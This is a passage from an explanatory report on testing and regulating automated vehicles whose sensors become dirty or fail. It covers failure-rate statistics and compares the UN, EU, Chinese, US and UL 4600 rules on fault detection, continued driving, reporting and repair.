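If 1,000 cars each had one such fault a month, the fleet would have 12,000 faults a year, and a failure rate of up to 0.1% would mean up to about 12 failures. One failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

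The same formula shows how little a small experiment can prove. Matos's car completed all five runs with severe noise in its satellite positioning. If those runs were independent tests of one case, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. In a workshop exercise, a release check that catches all 20 planted faults could still miss up to 14% of similar faults.

Runs count as independent only if one result doesn't largely determine the next. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 traffic situations with 30 nearly identical versions of each, and all 30 versions always end the same way, the tester has only 100 independent results, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%.

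The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample. Three thousand successes with slush on city streets are weak evidence about a cracked lens or about motorways. If a tester runs each of the 2,880 combinations once without a failure, each of the eight faults has 360 successes, and its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. Each combination has only one success, which is almost no evidence about that combination.

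A grid like this also gives every combination equal weight, although some are much more common on the road than others. To estimate a failure rate for a fleet, testers need to draw cases in proportion to how often they occur, or weight the results accordingly, but data on fault rates are scarce. A guided search can't provide this estimate because it selects for bad cases. Testers can use the search to find weaknesses, fix them, and then test the new software on a fresh random sample.

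Testing for needless stops requires a separate set of drives with clean sensors. To show with 95% confidence that the car makes fewer than one needless stop per 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours without any. Fifty simulators could finish that in two and a half days, but they would leave out many of the odd shadows, reflections and insects that cause false alarms on real roads. A fleet of 100 cars driving on real roads for ten hours a day would take three days.

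## What do regulations and standards require?

Regulators use two main systems to check new cars. Under type approval, the European system, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it in unlimited numbers. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the standards, and the government can act later if they prove unsafe. For a car with a muddy camera, the rules need to specify whether the car must detect the mud, whether it may keep driving, and who must show that the repair worked.

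### Two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS) with the same technical requirements. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, whether or not they use type approval. Twelve parties voted for the GTR, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three abstained.

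Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027. The GTR binds manufacturers only where a country has put it into national law.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists manufacturers' main duties. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures that covers the automated driving system (ADS) from design to the end of its service. The manufacturer must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. It must also monitor its cars on the road, report on their performance and fit them with a data recorder.

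The texts contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations (*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use.

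Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they can show that it is credible. Showing this could be difficult for sensor faults because few comparisons of simulated and real mud exist.

### Faults and fallback under the UN rules

Paragraph 6.1.4.2 of Regulation No. 185 deals with "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". Experts drafting the official guidance proposed an explanation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises. The three words have no separate meanings, and together they cover any failure in the system's ability to perform the driving task within its operational design domain (ODD). The proposal names three kinds of problem:

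- a warning from another vehicle system, such as low tyre pressure
- a fault that triggers no warning but that a human driver would notice, such as a car pulling to one side
- a fault in the ADS itself, such as a dead camera

The examples in the UN guidance are illustrative, but its definition helps classify mud on a sensor, which doesn't fit neatly under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. The cause hardly matters under this definition. If mud stops the car from detecting cyclists in conditions it was designed for, the car has lost part of its ability to drive, whether or not any component is broken.

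The rules do not require a car to stop for every fault. They require a report if the ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition (the UN's term for a minimal risk condition, or MRC) "when necessary", which implies that reaching one is sometimes unnecessary. A car that loses one of two overlapping cameras could therefore keep driving if the safety case covers that loss. If a car relies on a human fallback user who does not respond, it must reach an MRC by itself. A car without a fallback user must always be able to do so.

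GlobalAutoRegs reports that a late amendment to the GTR put a deceleration of 4 m/s² into two table entries on fallback to an MRC. This is the same moderate braking rate used to calculate the stopping distances earlier.

The guidance adds no duties to the regulations. Its latest draft is dated 13 November 2026, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). Until then, an authority and a manufacturer could reasonably disagree about whether a thin film of salt is an "abnormality".

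### What manufacturers must report

Manufacturers must also report system failures that compromise driving. A proposal from August 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would change which failures count. An earlier draft mentioned the failure of an "actuator", a part that moves something such as the brakes or steering. The new wording covers any hardware failure that compromises the system's ability to perform the whole driving task, which clearly includes a dead camera. It also covers a loss of redundancy or a reduction in capability, which could include the effect of mud on a sensor.

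The guidance will need a sensible threshold for reporting mud on a lens. If 1,000 robotaxis each wash a lens ten times a day, reporting every wash would produce 3.65 million reports a year. If the manufacturer reported only failed washes, authorities could see much more easily whether a washer or a detector had a design problem.

SAE International pointed out a gap in the reporting rules for unsafe stops. The rules also do not define an unsafe place or require a report of conflicts with other road users on the way to a minimal risk condition (MRC). A car that stops on a level crossing because of a muddy lens might therefore be reported as a sensor failure, with no mention of where it stopped. The gap seems to have survived the final amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of them mention changes to fallback and data recording, but none to this reporting rule. In September, according to GlobalAutoRegs,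 the United Kingdom still listed reporting and other duties after an MRC among the open questions.

The data recorder may not capture enough to explain a fault that develops slowly. The amended GTR specifies images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Those 14 seconds can show a lorry splashing the lens, but not slush building up over ten minutes. To investigate a slow fault, the manufacturer needs its own longer record of the camera's condition.

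The European Commission has proposed safety performance indicators to catch problems before a crash. It tested two, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.883 and 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving. Both measure how close the car comes to others, so a dirty sensor would affect them only after it had changed how the car drives. The number of failed sensor washes per 1,000 kilometres would probably give an earlier warning.

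### The European Union

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, since 2022. They cover vehicles that operate in a set area, vehicles that run a set route between two hubs, and automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself. Under a small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

The European Commission requires the manufacturer to describe its sensors and explain how the design keeps the car safe when something fails. The regulation's definitions allow the automated driving system (ADS) to keep driving in a degraded state after a component fails. It may continue in "normal operation" if it still preserves the minimum safety level, and otherwise switches to "emergency operation". It may also temporarily lower its maximum speed. The regulation lists low sun glaring into a camera separately, among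 "critical scenarios", so the manufacturer has to consider both broken cameras and working cameras blinded by glare.

The EU is more specific about when a vehicle may restart after a stop. Kröger and Brettin quote the rule that a vehicle may leave its MRC only after the ADS's self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. If slush caused the stop, a clear image after washing might be enough to confirm this, but a sensor with an intermittent cable fault could pass a self-check by chance.

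In Germany, a remote supervisor must approve a manoeuvre that the stopped car proposes, or suggest another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, if the automated driving system cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may do so. Kröger and Brettin find no instructions in the EU, German, Swiss or US rules for removing a car whose fault persists, or for partial failures such as losing a backup power supply. The EU leaves the procedure after a stop to the manufacturer's operating manual.

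In March 2026, the EU added more detailed requirements for valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit on vehicle numbers for that use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* sets a maximum speed of 30 kilometres an hour and requires the car to go directly to a minimal risk condition (MRC) if it sustains "recognised damage". The car may leave the MRC if a driver takes over in manual mode.

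This rule is strict but suits a car park, where traffic is slow and a car at 30 kilometres an hour stops within 13 metres, assuming half a second to react and braking of 4 m/s². On a motorway, the same rule could leave a car in a live lane because of a cracked side camera. The rule also applies only to "recognised" damage, so damage that the car does not detect does not trigger it. Mud does not normally count as damage, so the general rules would have to cover it.

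The amendment also lists test scenarios. In one, testers place the smallest object that the car must detect in up to eight positions, including behind a bend and at the top of a ramp. The manufacturer decides what that object is and how far away the car must react to it, and the approval authority sets the pass mark. The authority can also require extra scenarios from the car's ODD. If the ODD includes winter car parks, the authority could presumably repeat the test with slush on the camera.

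### China

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers Level 3 systems, which rely on a human as fallback, and Level 4 systems, which do not. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) describes the Chinese rules as building on the GTR with more detailed technical requirements.

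The standard specifies where a car should stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary. A Level 3 car must be able to change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre and should aim for the roadside, without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside. A Level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. Both must switch on their hazard lights.

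The lane-change requirement affects sensor design. A car with only one sensor on its right side could not safely change lanes to the right if that sensor failed, so the manufacturer needs either a second source of that view or a good argument that the failure is severe enough to justify stopping in the lane. Without a definition of "severe", the exception could encourage manufacturers to fit too few sensors.

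After such a stop, the driver of a Level 3 car must restart the powertrain before using the ADS again. This prevents the system from switching itself back on in traffic, and the restart may clear a crashed camera program. Restarting doesn't remove mud or realign a slipped lens, so it doesn't prove that the fault has been repaired.

### The United States

The United States has no unified federal system for certifying automated driving systems. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that federal vehicle standards do not explicitly address driverless systems, and that the states mainly govern how such cars operate on public roads.

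The United States voted for the GTR, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then decides how much of it to put into national law, and can decline in writing to adopt it.

Defect law covers some problems that no standard addresses. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it and provide a repair. Zoox's recall after its car drove into smoke and the investigation of Tesla's visibility detector both concern how software responds to poor visibility. But defect law usually takes effect after an incident, and it covers flaws in a design or a batch of vehicles, not a dirty lens on one robotaxi.

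Recalls produce the clearest public record of repairs because manufacturers report how many vehicles they have fixed. A robotaxi company that replaces a camera outside a recall has no comparable federal duty to show that it calibrated the new one correctly.

NHTSA's Standing General Order also requires companies to promptly report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of AI safety.

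*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that this pushes operators to keep detailed logs. A blurred camera that causes no crash does not trigger such a report.

California asks for more in the DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025), which records the date, time and place of each failure and offers nine codes for the cause. Hardware is code 2 and weather is code 4, and a company enters every code that applies. It might enter code 4 for a camera covered in slush, or codes 2 and 4 if the camera's washer had also failed. A broken brake sensor would also be code 2, so the codes alone cannot show how often cameras fail.

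NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until at least July 2027. Advice on checking repaired sensors would fit in one possible chapter, which covers maintenance, fleet operations and continuous safety monitoring.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for judging the safety of autonomous products. It calls for a safety case covering sensor faults, loss of performance and calibration, and the inspections and maintenance that safety depends on. It does not set a maximum amount of mud on a sensor or a fixed service interval. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) notes that developers often present safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to link each claim to its evidence and context.

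For a camera that gets dirty, part of the argument might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects dirt before it hides a pedestrian within stopping distance | Tests with real and simulated dirt, including the misses |
| The car drives safely until it reaches a depot or stops | Closed-loop tests on the roads where it operates |
| Technicians find and repair the cause | Exercises with planted faults, and records of repeat faults |
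| The assumptions still hold in service | Fleet data on dirt, failed washes and false alarms |

Maintenance intervals need the same kind of reasoning. If a camera's aim drifts by up to 0.02° a month and the software can tolerate an error of 0.1°, a check every five months would be enough if the workshop could measure the angle exactly. If it can measure only to within 0.02°, a camera may leave with that error already present, so the interval falls to four months. If fleet data later show a drift of 0.04° a month, the interval should fall to two months, but the car would stay on the four-month schedule unless someone updated the safety case.

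The weakness of a safety case is that the company making the argument also chooses most of the evidence. An independent assessor needs enough access and expertise to find omitted faults and doubtful assumptions, such as the claim that a camera and a lidar never fail together.

### Detection, driving on and repair

| Rules | Must the car detect a degraded sensor? | May it keep driving? | Who must show that the repair worked? |
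|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | In effect yes, if the fault reduces its ability to drive within its ODD | Yes, if it remains safe and an MRC is not necessary | The manufacturer manages safety throughout the car's life, but duties after an MRC are still under discussion |
| EU 2022/1426 | In effect yes, because the manufacturer must explain how the car handles failures | Yes, if it preserves the minimum safety level, perhaps at lower speed | Self-checks, an operator or both must confirm that the cause of an MRC is gone |
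| EU valet parking rules | The duty to stop depends on "recognised" damage | Not after recognised damage | A driver may take the car out of its MRC manually, without proof of repair |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Implied, because the response depends on the severity of the failure | Far enough to reach a suitable stopping place | Level 3 requires a restart, which does not prove a repair |
| US federal rules | No specific standard, but a failure to detect can be a safety defect | Mostly the company's decision, subject to state rules | The manufacturer reports on recall repairs, with no equivalent for routine ones |
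| UL 4600 (voluntary) | The safety case must deal with it | Yes, if the safety case supports it | The developer must argue that maintenance keeps the car safe |

The rules are weakest on repair. The EU comes closest to a general requirement, but it requires confirmation that the cause of a stop has gone, which is not the same as checking a new camera's calibration. That confirmation may not be required if a car drives to its depot without entering a minimal risk condition (MRC).

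### Who should set the thresholds?

One argument for letting manufacturers set thresholds is that some cars can tolerate more sensor degradation than others. Suppose one car's software begins to miss pedestrians when mud covers 15% of a camera's picture, while another car has a second camera and detects them reliably until 40%. A legal limit of 20% would let the first car drive dangerously between 15% and 20%, and make the second stop needlessly between 20% and 40%. A fixed limit can also become outdated as sensors improve. The industry groups OICA and CLEPA praised the UN rules for keeping "flexibility for innovation" (GlobalAutoRegs).

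A company has commercial reasons to choose a threshold that causes few stops. Outsiders cannot easily compare companies' figures, and a regulator may learn the thresholds only when something goes wrong. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for its detector's thresholds and error counts after a series of crashes.

Fixed tests hold every manufacturer to the same minimum, and a failed test is harder to argue away than a weak argument in a safety case. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that China's standard adds standardised test scenarios and clearer safety baselines to the UN approach. The UN rules would also benefit from more fixed tests, since the United Kingdom has found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

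But a car can pass a short, predictable test without being safe. Ten successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. If the mud always has the same shape, engineers can also tune the detector to that shape, deliberately or not.

A better test would specify the required result and use varied dirt patterns. The authority could place a dummy at the car's stopping distance, choose a dirt pattern that the manufacturer has not seen, and require the car either to detect the dummy or to have slowed enough to stop within its remaining view. The manufacturer could choose any sensors and alarm threshold. As with the slush test, this test would also have to include drives with clean sensors.

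The British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, in its *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), proposes a "Minimum Equipment List" that could help decide whether a car may keep driving. It lists the subsystems that must be free of faults in each driving mode, with different lists for degraded modes. A motorway list might require a working view to the rear on both sides, while a list for slow driving to a depot might require less. Because mud reduces a sensor's performance gradually, the list would need to include minimum sensing ranges as well as the names of parts. An authority could approve the list before the car goes on the road, and technicians could check a repaired car against the full list before they release it.
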